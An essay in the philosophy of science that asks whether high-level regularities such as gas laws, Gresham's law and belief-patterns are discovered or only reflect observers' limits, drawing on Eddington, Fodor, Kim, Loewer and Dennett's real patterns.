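# Are high-level regularities discovered, or are they only the ones finite minds can register?

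## The question and what could count as evidence

A high-level regularity is a relation between large-scale features of the world that holds across many cases, supports prediction, and can be stated without mentioning particles. Examples include the gas laws, the rise in the price of bread after a bad harvest, and the tendency of people who believe it is raining to take umbrellas. Some philosophers and scientists hold that such regularities belong to the world as fully as the motions of particles do. Others suspect that they reflect the limits of the creatures who rely on them, who cannot see single molecules and could not do the calculations even if they could see them.

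### A box of gas

A sealed box of roughly forty litres, at room temperature and ordinary pressure, holds about 10^24 molecules of gas. A low-level, or micro, description gives the position and velocity of every molecule, which takes six numbers per molecule, or about 6 × 10^24 in total. A high-level, or macro, description gives the pressure P, the volume V and the temperature T. To a good approximation these obey the law PV = NkT, where N is the number of molecules and k is a constant. An engineer who halves the volume and holds the temperature fixed can predict that the pressure will double, without knowing the position of any molecule.

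The step from the long list to the short one is a coarse-graining, a many-to-one map from detailed states to less detailed ones. For temperature, the map is an average over molecular speeds, and it is many-to-one because a vast number of different arrangements of speeds share the same average. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, writes temperature as T = (1/3)m⟨v²⟩(1 ± 1/√N), in units that make k equal to 1. Here m is the mass of a molecule, ⟨v²⟩ is the mean squared speed, N is the number of molecules, and 1/√N is the rough relative size of chance fluctuations. The fluctuations are about one part in a trillion for 10^24 molecules, but about ten per cent for a hundred molecules, which makes temperature much less useful at that scale.

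Coarse-graining is easy, since you can average any set of quantities. In *Time, and Time Again (in Thermal Physics)*, the philosopher of physics Katie Robertson imagines replacing the positions and momenta of all philosophers of science with their common centre of mass. This is a valid many-to-one map, but it doesn't help with prediction if the only way to work out where the centre of mass will go next is to track each philosopher. The high-level variables of a gas are more useful, because their present values are enough to predict their future ones. A set of high-level variables with this property is called autonomous.

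Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?*, gives a more exact version, with a kettle as the example. Let B be the fact that the water is at 100°C, let A be the fact that it boils, and let b be the exact molecular motions that make up B. Autonomy then requires two things:

- P(A | b) > P(A): the molecular motions do bear on whether the kettle boils.
- P(A | B and b) ≈ P(A | B): given the temperature, the exact motions add almost nothing.

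Swapping two molecules doesn't change how the kettle boils. In statistical terms, B "screens off" b. The second condition is usually only approximate, because a few unusual micro-arrangements lead to a different outcome, and it presupposes normal background conditions (the kettle is not on top of Everest). So autonomy comes in degrees. The low level still matters, since, as Robertson points out, atoms obeying classical physics would be unstable, and without quantum mechanics there would be no kettle.

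### Eddington's net and Simon's remark

The astronomer Arthur Eddington gave the best-known statement of the worry in *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939, reprinted 2019). An ichthyologist casts a net into the sea, looks over the catch and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long and that all sea creatures have gills. An onlooker objects that the sea holds plenty of smaller creatures, which slip through the mesh. The ichthyologist replies, "what my net can't catch isn't fish." A more tactful onlooker then remarks that measuring the net would have been an easier way to reach the conclusion about length. The net stands for observers' sensory and intellectual equipment, and the catch stands for physical science.

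Retellings of Eddington's parable tend to drop the generalisation about gills, but it matters as much as the one about the two-inch minimum length. Nobody could have deduced the gills from the net, so the ichthyologist had to look at the fish. A later catch might include a creature without gills and refute that generalisation, but no later catch can refute the one about length. The parable thus contains one regularity that comes from the equipment and one that does not, and it gives a rough way to tell them apart.

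Eddington's own target was the fundamental laws of physics, rather than gas laws or species. The philosopher C. D. Broad explained in a 1940 review, *Sir Arthur Eddington's The Philosophy of Physical Science*, that Eddington thought observers could in principle foresee all these laws by studying their own equipment. He even claimed to derive constants of nature this way, including the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's, about 1,840. If purely objective laws existed anywhere, he expected them in the parts of biology and psychology most remote from mathematical physics. Modern skeptics take nearly the opposite view, since they suspect the high-level sciences but not particle physics. Eddington had some trouble explaining why solid, lasting, visible objects suit the human intellect so well without any help from theory. He answered that brains and nervous systems select and concentrate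 stimuli so as to present a steady world.

Broad granted that some apparent laws of nature might really be facts about observers, but he held that each alleged case needs its own derivation, checked by someone competent. Likewise, anyone who attributes a gas law or a species to observers has to show how observers produce it.

Herbert Simon raised a related possibility in "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962). Many complex systems are hierarchic, meaning that their parts consist of smaller parts. On Simon's theory, the parts interact strongly within themselves and only weakly with each other, which makes the systems easier to understand. He suggested that complex systems without a hierarchy "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding" (quoted in *Simon on complexity*, 2013), because analysing one would mean tracking more interactions than a person's memory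 and computing power could handle. Simon's limit is on what people can work out after observing something, whereas the mesh of Eddington's net limits what the ichthyologist can catch.

Simon declined to say whether people understand the world because it is hierarchic, or find it hierarchic because they miss whatever is not. He thought the first explanation was at least half the truth, because complex systems that evolve would tend to be hierarchic. He also judged that systems in which everything interacts about equally with everything else are rare in nature. This second judgement is weak evidence because it rests on the systems scientists had managed to describe, and they may have missed the non-hierarchic ones, as Simon himself suggested. *Simon on complexity* reports an impression that many complexity theorists today would not accept that social processes commonly have the structure he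 described. If those theorists are right, researchers can recognise some non-hierarchic systems even when they cannot predict them well.

### Three answers

The *discovery answer* is that high-level regularities hold whether or not any mind registers them, and that something about the world sets them apart from arbitrary groupings. Robertson takes this side about autonomy, arguing that biologists do biology because most of the quantum detail really is irrelevant once the biological facts are in place, not because quantum physics is too hard for them.

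On the *limits answer*, high-level regularities depend on the limits of observers' senses, memory and computing power. Robertson rejects this answer, but first presents the case for it. It would be astonishing if nature happened to come in layers that scientists can study one at a time. Yet science could hardly advance without such layers, since nobody can consult particle physics every time a bridge needs building. One may therefore suspect that limited minds added them. Robertson replies that this makes the success of the high-level sciences look like luck, because if chemists ignore most of physics only because they cannot cope with it, there is no explanation of why ignoring it works so well.

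This is a good argument against the limits answer, but it does not establish the discovery answer, because it does not rule out a third position. On the *selection answer*, the world contains many regularities, and an observer's limits and interests determine which of them it registers. This position does not need luck to explain why our groupings work, since creatures that try out many groupings and keep the ones they can use will end up with groupings that work. High-level regularities can therefore be discovered even if our limits explain why we register those and not others, although the "or" in the question suggests that the two descriptions exclude each other.

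The position of the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt is hard to classify. *The Ontology of Complex Systems* (1994) describes levels of organisation as families of things of similar size that interact mostly with one another, and as peaks of regularity and predictability at certain scales. Wimsatt holds that these levels are a deep and non-arbitrary feature of the natural world. He adds that they are almost certainly a feature of any world that intelligent beings could inhabit or understand, which he says gives his view an almost Kantian flavour (Kant held that some of the order in experience comes from the conditions under which minds can have experience at all). The first claim belongs to the discovery answer. The second describes a selection effect, but one that operates on whole worlds, because a world without levels would almost certainly contain no observers.

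Part of the difficulty is that "are they real?" runs together three questions.

1. Does the regularity exist without observers? Compressed gas pushed back harder long before anyone measured it, and a defender of the limits answer can admit as much.
2. Does the world privilege this regularity over others? There are countless ways to coarse-grain a box of gas. Autonomy is the obvious candidate for a privilege, since most of those ways lack it.
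3. Are there regularities that human observers miss? The same gas might have other autonomous variables that nobody has thought of, or that nobody could think of.

Showing that a regularity exists doesn't settle whether it is privileged or whether the list of regularities is complete. Successful prediction is good evidence that a regularity exists, much weaker evidence that it is privileged, and no evidence that the list is complete. The discovery and selection answers differ over whether the regularities are privileged, but not over whether they exist. There may be regularities we have missed if the discovery answer is right, and there must be some if the selection answer is right. The limits answer is that the regularities are not privileged and, in its strongest form, that they do not exist either.

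### Four tests

One test is whether a mind with unlimited memory and computing power would still need the regularity. Such a mind doesn't seem to need it for prediction. The molecular facts b already fix the temperature B, so P(A | B and b) equals P(A | b), and a mind that knows b gains nothing by being told B. Under Robertson's second condition, an observer who keeps B and discards b can still predict A almost as well. That would be true for the unlimited mind too, as long as the probabilities are objective. The dispute is over whether such a mind would be missing something if it never noticed this fact. Philosophical arguments bear on that question most directly, including Daniel Dennett's account of patterns in terms of shorter descriptions. Theorems help where they show that a high-level description is the best available to any reasoner of a given kind.

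The convergence test is whether differently built observers arrive at the same regularities. The reasoning behind it comes from Wimsatt, who calls a thing robust if people can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. If three methods each go wrong one time in five, and their errors are independent, all three will go wrong together in only one case in 125. The argument depends on that independence. Wimsatt's example of a failure is the agreement between IQ tests, which looked impressive until people noticed that the designers of new tests had picked questions partly for their agreement with old ones.

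Agreement among people is limited evidence that high-level regularities are discovered. Broad reports Eddington's distinction between personal subjectivity, which comes from one individual's position and motion, and generic subjectivity, which comes from the equipment of the whole species. Comparing human observers can reveal the personal kind but not most of the generic kind. Research on perception and on classification in different cultures helps somewhat, and trained neural networks help more, provided that they did not simply absorb human categories from their training data. Theorems are also relevant, because they state conditions under which two learners must end up with matching categories. Even perfect convergence would not settle the question, since all the observers anyone can compare are finite, and they might agree for that reason.

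**The better-instruments test** is whether a regularity survives when observation improves. The bacterial mesosome did not. Electron microscopists took it for a new kind of organelle, and it appeared under a variety of treatments, but its size and number changed with how they prepared the cells. Wimsatt reports that by the mid-1980s biologists had a virtual recipe book for producing or avoiding mesosomes, and strong evidence that they were infoldings of the cell membrane caused by the preparation.

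Critics of statistical mechanics, the theory that derives the behaviour of gases and other bulk matter from their particles, have feared that the one-way character of processes such as the melting of ice should also disappear with better measurements, if physicists choose their coarse-graining to match the precision of their measurements. Robertson, who defends coarse-graining in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy* (2018), replies that measurement precision plays no part in the derivation, and that the right coarse-graining is the one that uncovers autonomous behaviour. This kind of evidence can be sought in physics and the history of science. The quantum revolution is encouraging because it left ecology and geology much as they were. The test is limited, though, because instruments mainly extend the senses, and Eddington's net stood for the intellect as well.

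No one can show people a regularity that human beings cannot register, because being shown it would let them register it. Eddington's ichthyologist, who held that whatever his net could not catch was not fish, would dismiss any less direct evidence as guesswork. Indirect evidence is still possible, however. A mathematician may prove that a system has further autonomous variables without being able to use them. In a simulated world, the programmer knows every basic law and can search for large-scale regularities that an inhabitant or a human spectator would overlook. A machine may predict successfully from features that its makers cannot put into words, although this shows only that people have not yet registered the regularity, and they may still learn to.

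A clear positive result here would strongly support the selection answer. Failure to find one would be only weak evidence against it, because we would probably fail even if such regularities existed.

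## The argument from the special sciences

Jerry Fodor made the most influential philosophical argument that high-level regularities are features of the world. It concerns the special sciences, which are all the sciences other than fundamental physics. In the early 1970s, many philosophers expected economics, psychology and biology to reduce to physics eventually. In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) argued that they probably won't, and that the reason has nothing to do with how much people can see or calculate.

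In this argument, a special-science law S1 → S2 ("S1 situations bring about S2 situations") reduces to physics if there is a physical law P1 → P2 and two bridge laws, S1 ↔ P1 and S2 ↔ P2, that match each high-level kind with a physical kind. Ruth Garrett Millikan, in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, gives the example of a law known to cooks, that baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour. A chemist identifies baking soda with NaHCO3, the sour taste with the presence of hydrogen ions, and the contents of the bubbles with carbon dioxide. Given these identifications, the cooks' law follows from chemistry.

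### Gresham's law

Fodor's own example, Gresham's law, is harder to reduce. According to this law, when two kinds of money have the same face value but one is intrinsically worth more, people hoard the more valuable kind and spend the other. The law is supposed to explain, for instance, why Germans hoarded gold in the 1920s after large quantities of paper money entered the economy. Loewer discusses this case at length in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?* (2009).

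Some monetary exchanges involve strings of wampum, some involve dollar bills, and some involve signing a cheque. Fodor accepts that every one of them is a physical event. But a physical description that covered all of them would be "wildly disjunctive", meaning a long list of unlike items joined by "or". It would also have to cover every system of money that there could be, because a law has to hold for possible cases as well as actual ones. The argument then runs as follows:

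1. There are lawful generalisations about monetary exchanges.
2. Monetary exchanges have no physical description in common, apart from a long list of alternatives.
3. Such a list does not pick out a physical kind, that is, a class of things that physical laws are about.

So monetary exchange is a kind in economics but not in physics, and Gresham's law does not reduce.

The third premise needs defending. If P1 leads by physical law to Q1, and P2 leads by physical law to Q2, then anything that is P1 or P2 leads to Q1 or Q2, and Fodor has to explain why that isn't a law too. He gives the example of two laws, that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis and that friction causes heat. He doesn't think it is a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate synthesis or heat. The example is persuasive, but Fodor admits that he can't define kinds and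 laws independently of each other, since kinds are whatever laws are about and laws are generalisations that connect kinds.

Special-science laws have exceptions because many different physical states can count as the same special-science kind. Some of the physical states that count as bad money entering an economy may not lead to any of the states that count as hoarding, even though no physical law is broken. Economists could remove the exceptions by treating each physical form of money as a separate kind, but then they would have no generalisations about money.

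Fodor thinks a reductionist can explain why there are special sciences only by saying that people know too little. On this view, if particles weren't so small, or if brains were on the outside where we could look at them, we would do physics instead of palaeontology and neurology instead of psychology. Fodor replies that there are special sciences "because of the way the world is put together". He imagines an immortal "econophysicist" who, once history is over, compiles a list, in physical terms, of everything that was a monetary exchange. The items on the list would still not form a physical kind, so even complete observation would not turn economics into a branch of physics.

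But Fodor also writes that physics develops the classification that best suits its purposes, and that other scientific purposes may require different ones. If so, his position is close to the selection answer, because scientists' purposes determine which generalisations they look for, but the truth of those generalisations still depends on the world.

In a 1997 sequel, *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous After All These Years*, Fodor acknowledged that it is hard to see why there are any high-level regularities if so many different physical processes underlie each one. The movements of particles somehow converge on stable large-scale behaviour, and Fodor admitted, in a passage that Loewer quotes, "I don't even know how to think about why." He suggested that the question was almost as hard as why there is anything at all. Robertson complained that the limits answer makes the success of the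 high-level sciences look like luck. Fodor's account has the same problem, because he insists that the regularities exist but cannot explain why they do.

### Kim's jade

Jaegwon Kim did not dispute multiple realization, the claim that physically different things can make up one high-level kind, but he drew nearly the opposite conclusion from it. *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (Kim 1992) compares such kinds with jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose people have checked millions of samples of jade and found them all green, then learn from their records that every sample was jadeite. "Jade is green" is really two laws, one for each mineral, and these people have excellent evidence for the law about jadeite but none for the law about nephrite. Jade is therefore not projectible, because what people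 learn from observed jade does not carry over to unobserved jade.

Kim attributes the problem to the hidden "or". Suppose observations have confirmed that all Fs are G. The same observations fit the claim that everything that is either F or H is G, whatever H is. If they confirmed that claim, they would also confirm its consequence that all Hs are G, even though nobody has observed an H. Some uses of "or" don't cause this problem. Every emerald is either African or non-African, but the two sorts are alike in the ways that matter, so we can generalise from one to the other.

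Kim argues that pain may be like jade. Suppose psychologists have shown that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety in humans. If this happens because of how human brains are wired, it gives us no reason to expect the same of Martians with different wiring. We would then have separate theories of human pain, reptilian pain and so on, each reducible to that species' physiology, but no general science of pain. Kim allows that people have a single concept of pain, and that all pains may share a pattern of typical causes and effects, but he denies that the concept has to correspond to any kind in the natural world.

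Fodor replied that confirmation depends on the predicates we use as well as on the things they apply to. Even if "pain" and the long physical list applied to exactly the same things in every physically possible world, evidence could support generalisations about pain without supporting generalisations stated with the list. Kim had already objected that this move identifies a problem without solving it, and he is right, since Fodor doesn't explain what "pain" has that the list lacks. Fodor's better reply is that whether there are laws about pain, and whether physically different pains obey them, is an empirical question that philosophers cannot settle by reflecting on multiple realization.

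A little evidence about money comes from the economist R. A. Radford, who described in 1945 how cigarettes served as currency in the prisoner-of-war camp where he had been held. All cigarettes had the same value in trade, so prisoners paid with the poorer ones, and the popular brands rarely appeared in the camp shop. Gresham's law, a generalisation about metal coins, had carried over to tobacco, contrary to what Kim's analogy would lead us to expect. Kim could answer that the traders all still had human brains, and that the law may be a local one about human beings. A better test would therefore need traders who are built differently.

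### Biology as a tool for limited minds

Alexander Rosenberg used multiple realization to argue that high-level regularities are only the ones finite minds can register. His *Instrumental Biology* (1994) starts from the fact that natural selection depends on what a structure does for survival and reproduction, not on what it is made of, so two structures with the same effects do equally well. Over time, selection produces great physical variety within each functional category, as with the wings of birds, bats and insects. The relation between functions and molecules becomes too complicated for people to follow, and biologists have to rely on rough generalizations about functions. Rosenberg regarded these as tools that a mind without our limits on calculation would not need. He thought that physics and chemistry, by contrast, describe the world as it is.

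This partly meets Broad's demand that anyone who attributes a regularity to observers should show how the observers produce it. Rosenberg's mechanism explains why the physical detail is beyond us. But it depends on multiple realization being common in living things, and Lawrence Shapiro denies that multiple realization is widespread in nature. Rosenberg (2001) discusses Shapiro's work in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*.

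The mechanism also counts against Rosenberg's conclusion. If physically different wings did equally well because they all kept an animal in the air, they shared an effect, and that effect helped determine which animals left offspring long before there were biologists. Rosenberg could reply that each animal survived because of its own molecules, and that the grouping is ours. But his explanation of the physical variety relies on that same grouping, since it assumes that different structures can have the same effect.

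The argument is also hard to confine to biology. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, points out that atoms and molecules are high-level compared with quantum fields, and that even the Standard Model of particle physics is an approximation to some deeper theory. Someone who regards all high-level things as convenient fictions has to say the same of every entity in every empirically confirmed theory, and of scientists too. This is awkward for the strongest form of the limits answer, which explains why there seem to be high-level regularities by appealing to observers with limited memories, because those observers are also high-level things. The objection doesn't affect the weaker claim that high-level regularities exist but are not privileged.

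### Laplace's demon and Dennett's Martians

Philosophers had already been examining Rosenberg's claim about a mind without our limits. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position of every particle and all the forces acting on them, and could calculate the past and future. Laplace's demon, as it is now known, could predict the path of every gold atom in Germany in the 1920s. Loewer notes that it still might not know that gold coins were going out of circulation. He therefore imagines a "super Laplacian demon" that also knows which physical states count as money, hoarding and so on. According to Loewer, Fodor and the philosopher Philip Kitcher think that even this demon would lack an explanation, because it would not see that bad money has the same result elsewhere.

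Kitcher's example comes from John Arbuthnot, who found in the early eighteenth century that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of 82 years. If a majority of girls had been equally likely each year, the chance of this would have been 1 in 2^82, or about 1 in 5 × 10^24. The demon could derive each birth from the motions of particles and add up the totals, but Kitcher says the regularity would still look like a gigantic coincidence. R. A. Fisher explained it by natural selection. When one sex is scarcer among adults, its members have more offspring on average, so parents who produce more of that sex have more grandchildren. This pushes the sex ratio at reproductive age towards one to one. Weslake, setting out this explanation in *Statistical Mechanical Imperialism*, attributes the surplus of boys at birth to the difference between the death rates of boys and girls.

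Daniel Dennett made a similar point in "True Believers" (1981). He imagined Martians who can predict everything people do by calculating the motions of particles, without thinking of people as having beliefs or desires. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict the exact movements of the broker's fingers on the telephone dial and vibrations of the vocal cords. But countless other movements, including those of a different broker, would have led to the same purchase and had the same effect on the market. Dennett says that if the Martians do not see this, they have missed a real pattern.

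The Martians do not need the convenience of thinking in terms of share purchases, but they have missed the fact that different finger movements would have led to the same purchase. That would be a fact even if nobody had noticed it. But the Martians could discover it with the physics they already have, by repeating the calculation with other finger movements or another broker. Loewer says much the same about his super demon, which could check every physical state in which bad money enters an economy and find out whether hoarding follows. For a law with exceptions, the demon would also have to know which exceptions count against the law, and Loewer thinks Fodor never explained how to tell. Apart from that, the Martians and the demon miss the regularity only because they have not asked about it.

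The Martians in Dennett's thought experiment could ask the same question about any other collection of motions, and most of the answers would be useless. Share purchases are a better choice than most because they are largely autonomous, in Robertson's sense. Once you know that the broker has ordered 500 shares, his finger movements add almost nothing to a forecast of the market. Dennett later proposed a different standard, whether a pattern permits a shorter description of the data. The thought experiment supports only the claim that the pattern exists.

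Elliott Sober rejected the further claim that the high-level explanation is the better one. "The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism" (1999) discusses Hilary Putnam's example of a rigid square peg that goes through a square hole in a board, but not through a round hole whose diameter equals the side of the square. Putnam preferred to explain this by the shapes and the rigidity of the materials, because that explanation covers pegs of any material. An explanation in terms of this particular peg's atoms covers fewer cases but gives more detail. Sober thinks both are correct and there is no objective rule for choosing between them. Robertson reports that Sober also questioned Fodor's third premise, asking why a smattering of "or" should prevent reduction.

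A defender of Fodor can say that the number of cases an explanation covers is not a matter of taste. Sober can agree, since his point is that people may reasonably differ over how much detail to give up for wider coverage. If he is right, the explanation that Kitcher's demon lacks is not necessarily better than the one it has. That would remove one reason for thinking that high-level regularities are objectively privileged, without casting doubt on their existence.

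### Loewer's answer to Fodor's puzzle

Barry Loewer tried to explain the regularities that Fodor could not. He first argued that Fodor's laws cannot be something over and above physics. His argument compares two worlds with exactly the same physical facts and physical laws, where Gresham's law is also a basic law of nature in only one of them. People hoard the same coins in both worlds. Their behavior would also have matched if the government had not printed the paper money, because the physical facts and laws settle that too. Economists in the two worlds would collect the same evidence and make equally good predictions. The additional law therefore makes almost no difference.

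Loewer prefers a more modest view, on which the special sciences have their own concepts and methods but describe aspects of a structure that physics generates. His view is very close to the selection answer, because he says these aspects are "especially salient to us" and suited to investigation in terms other than those of physics.

Given only that an ice cube is floating in a bucket of warm water, the laws of motion allow the ice to melt, but they also allow it to grow, or the contents of the bucket to disperse into a cloud shaped like the Queen. Each of these outcomes follows from some arrangement of the molecules that fits the description. Loewer (2011), in *The emergence of time's arrows and special science laws from physics*, therefore adopts David Albert's proposal to add two things to the fundamental laws. The first is that the universe began in a state of very low entropy (entropy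 measures, roughly, how large a share of the possible microscopic arrangements fits a given large-scale description). The second is a uniform probability distribution over the microscopic states compatible with that beginning. Together with the laws, these additions give a probability to every physically possible history, and in nearly all of the probable ones the ice melts.

Loewer conjectures that the same package yields every other special-science regularity. Fodor had asked why there is anything except physics, and Loewer suggests the answer is "because there is physics". For Gresham's law, the conjecture implies that the introduction of bad money makes the hoarding of good money highly probable, given the low-entropy beginning and the markets, legal systems and other conditions that the law needs.

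Nobody has calculated or could calculate this probability, and Weslake doubts that there is evidence for it. The distribution has passed its tests in thermodynamics, but many other distributions give the same results there and different results elsewhere, and the evidence does not favour Loewer's over those. Albert had argued that the package even explains why spatulas are more likely to be in kitchens than in bathrooms. Weslake replies that a low-entropy beginning is equally compatible with aliens who keep moving spatulas into bathrooms and leave no trace, and asks what in the package makes that improbable. So Loewer has shown how physics could give rise to economic regularities without showing that it does.

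This account also has a human element. Loewer and Albert take the laws of nature to be the axioms of the system that best combines simplicity with informativeness. In *From Arbuthnot to Boltzmann* (2011), Frisch argues that this standard is partly pragmatic and in tension with their view that physics is fundamental to everything else.

### If the premises are true

Fodor's argument has three premises. He assumes the first, that there are lawful generalisations about money, so the argument is not evidence for it. The second is that monetary exchanges have no physical description in common. If so, physicists cannot replace the word "money" with a short expression of their own. The third is that a long list of physical descriptions joined by "or" is not a physical kind. If all three are true, Gresham's law does not reduce to physics by matching kinds with kinds. Loewer accepts all of this and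 still thinks the law follows from physical facts.

Fodor's claim about how the world is put together is therefore correct in one respect. A mind that could follow every particle would find that monetary exchanges vary physically and that bad money still drives out good. This refutes the claim that such regularities do not exist without limited observers. To show that economic kinds are also objectively privileged, Fodor would need an account of kinds that does not depend on anyone's purposes, and he says he doesn't have one.

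He also observes that any two things, however different physically, have indefinitely many properties in common, and he asks why laws should not connect some of those properties. If laws can connect them, there is no reason to expect human scientists to have found all of those laws. The argument, which was meant to show that the special sciences do not depend on our epistemic position, therefore allows for special sciences that no human has thought of.

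## Patterns as compressed descriptions

Dennett's Martians overlooked a pattern in the stockbroker's movements, but the thought experiment gave no way to tell such a pattern from an arbitrary grouping. Dennett (1991) took up this problem in *Real Patterns*, where he asked whether beliefs are real. He compared them with centres of gravity, which are abstract points that physicists find very useful. He contrasted these with the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost, which is just as well defined but has no use in any science. He looked to the mathematics of data compression for a standard that would favour centres of gravity over points like this one.

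### The bar code

Dennett printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. Without noise, every row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, starting with black, so the frame shows five black bars. He called this pattern "bar code" and added random noise to it, more in some frames than in others.

One way to send such a frame is to list the colour of every dot. This list, the bit map, takes 900 bits and works for any frame. It takes fewer bits to state the rule and then list the dots that break it. On Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

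The saving depends on the noise. If each dot has a probability p of breaking the rule, the best possible code for the exceptions needs, on average, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per dot. For 900 dots, this gives:

| Dots that break the rule | Bits needed for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 40% | 874 |
| 50% | 900 |

At 50% noise, the rule predicts the dots no better than a coin toss, so there is no pattern left. The sender must also state the rule itself. If that takes 50 bits, a bar code with 40% noise doesn't count as a real pattern in a frame of 900 dots, because describing the exceptions takes only 26 fewer bits than sending every dot. In a frame of 90,000 dots, the saving would be about 2,600 bits, and the bar code would easily count.

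The words "whether or not anyone can concoct it" matter even in this simple case. The obvious way to record an exception is to give its position, which takes about 10 bits. At that rate, 225 exceptions take about 2,250 bits, far more than the bit map. Someone who knew no better code would wrongly conclude that a frame with 25% noise had no pattern.

Giving each frame a name and sending only the name would not shorten the message for most frames, because a system that can name every possible frame needs 2^900 names, and most of these will be as long as the bit map. Few frames have a pattern for the same reason. There are far fewer short descriptions than frames, so in any one system fewer than one frame in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

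The length of a description also depends on the language. Suñé and Martínez point out in *Real patterns and indispensability* that changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, however long the data. That amount could matter for a frame of 900 dots, but not for a very large data set.

### Jones and Brown

So far the criterion doesn't mention observers. But Dennett also says that a pattern is by definition a candidate for recognition, and he calls the link to observers "loose but unbreakable". People see the bars because human eyes detect edges. Hardly anyone would notice that a moderately noisy frame wasn't random if it were written as a string of hexadecimal digits, each standing for four dots. Creatures with other senses or interests might perceive patterns that are invisible to us, and Dennett says these patterns "would be there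 all along".

Two gamblers, Jones and Brown, bet on the colour of the next dot. Jones uses the bar code pattern and accepts a high error rate. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a more complicated pattern that is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich with much less work.

Suppose Jones is wrong about one dot in three. Listing his exceptions takes about 826 bits per frame and listing Brown's takes about 258, so Brown's pattern gives the shorter description unless it takes over 560 bits more to state. At even odds, Jones wins on average a third of his stake per bet, while Brown wins nine-tenths. If Jones can place three bets in the time Brown needs to calculate one, Jones earns slightly more. Both patterns give a shorter description than the bit map, so both are real by Dennett's criterion.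 Which one to use depends on how serious errors are and how much time and effort calculation takes, and Dennett thinks evolution and culture have settled most such choices for us.

Brown's pattern merely refines Jones's. Dennett then imagines Jones and Brown interpreting a woman called Ella, each with a different account of what she believes and wants. Both predict her behaviour well, but they disagree about some crucial cases, including whether she will kill herself. Dennett holds that if neither can find any order in the other's successes, no deeper fact makes one account the true one, and the choice is up to the observer.

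This conclusion is premature. If each of them is wrong about one yes-or-no question in ten, and their errors are independent, they will agree 82% of the time and be right almost 99% of the time when they agree. Anyone who consulted both would predict Ella better than either alone, and could compress the record of her behaviour further. Dennett may still be right that neither account gives her real beliefs, but by his own standard a third description that combines the two is better than either.

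Success in betting distinguishes beliefs from star signs. Astrology also offers a detailed system of patterns, but Dennett remarks that people have got rich only by selling them, not by betting on them. He gives the selection answer, that the world determines which patterns support winning bets and observers choose among those.

### The Game of Life

Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a simulation invented by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off. Every cell has eight neighbours, and at each tick of the clock a single rule fixes its next state:

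- If exactly two neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is.
- If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next tick.
- In all other cases, the cell is off at the next tick.

In this world, people can do what Laplace's demon does. Nothing is hidden, and anyone who knows the present state of the grid can work out the next one exactly.

Some arrangements of cells are worth naming. A glider is a group of five "on" cells that reappears in the same shape after four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. If it meets nothing, it will move 100 cells along the diagonal in 400 ticks, which can be predicted without applying the rule. The cells themselves don't move but only switch on and off, and after twelve ticks the glider shares no cells with the original. An arrangement called an eater can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. The rule for cells has no exceptions, but generalisations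 about gliders and eaters need qualifications such as "usually" and "provided nothing gets in the way".

In principle, one can build a universal computer in the Game of Life, with streams of gliders as its tape. William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would take about 10^13 cells. At one millimetre per cell, the screen would be three kilometres across, and the machine viewed whole would look like a hazy glow. Since it can run any program, it can play chess against itself. An observer who knows how to read it can think about the symbols on the tape instead of the gliders, or about White's best move instead of the symbols. Otherwise, the observer would have to update a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, applying the rule roughly 10^18 times. The interpretation has to be reasonably short, because a long enough code book could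 turn almost any array of cells into a game of chess. Tyler Millhouse has proposed a measure that takes the interpretation's length into account.

Dennett calls this saving compression, but it differs from the saving in the bar code. The starting arrangement and the rule are enough to record an entire history of the Life world exactly, without reference to gliders. Adding the gliders to that record would not shorten it. Gliders save calculation instead. A mind that could calculate without effort would have no use for this saving. Yet it follows from Conway's rule, independently of anyone's mind, that gliders provide a saving of this size and most other groups of five cells do not.

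Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, approves of the Game of Life example but warns against taking it as a model of the world. The Life world has a privileged bottom level, the cells, which determines everything else. Physicists have no such level, because they have not unified their most fundamental theories, the Standard Model and general relativity, and they agree that both are incomplete. The cells also don't really act on one another, since the computer running the program produces their changes. Finally, a glider can be found in only one kind of data, whereas scientists can detect temperature in many independent ways.

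The lack of a bottom level is a problem for Dennett's criterion, because the criterion needs a bit map to compare a description's length against. Ladyman treats the particles of a gas as the bit map, but the gas law does little to shorten an exact list of 10^24 positions and velocities. As Ladyman says, patterns in science are mostly "lossy", meaning they let us recover the underlying behaviour only approximately or as probabilities.

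The law is much better at compressing a table of laboratory readings. Recording 1,000 pressure measurements to one part in a million takes about 20 bits per reading. If the law predicts each reading to within about one part in a thousand, only about 10 bits per reading still have to be listed, so the table shrinks by about half. But somebody had to decide to measure pressure. The criterion can show that the readings contain a real pattern, but not that pressure was a better quantity to record than any other average.

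### A stricter definition

The criterion also counts too many patterns as real. If a rule places every bar in a clean frame one dot too far to the right, it gets about 10% of the dots wrong. Describing the frame with that rule and correcting its errors still takes comfortably fewer bits than the bit map, so the shifted pattern counts as real, as do countless other near-copies.

In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter definition, which Suñé and Martínez analyze term by term. A pattern must be projectible, meaning that it can be used to calculate cases not yet observed. It must also carry information about some data more efficiently than the bit map does. Finally, it must not be redundant, so it doesn't count if a physically possible device could calculate the same data from another real pattern that requires less computation.

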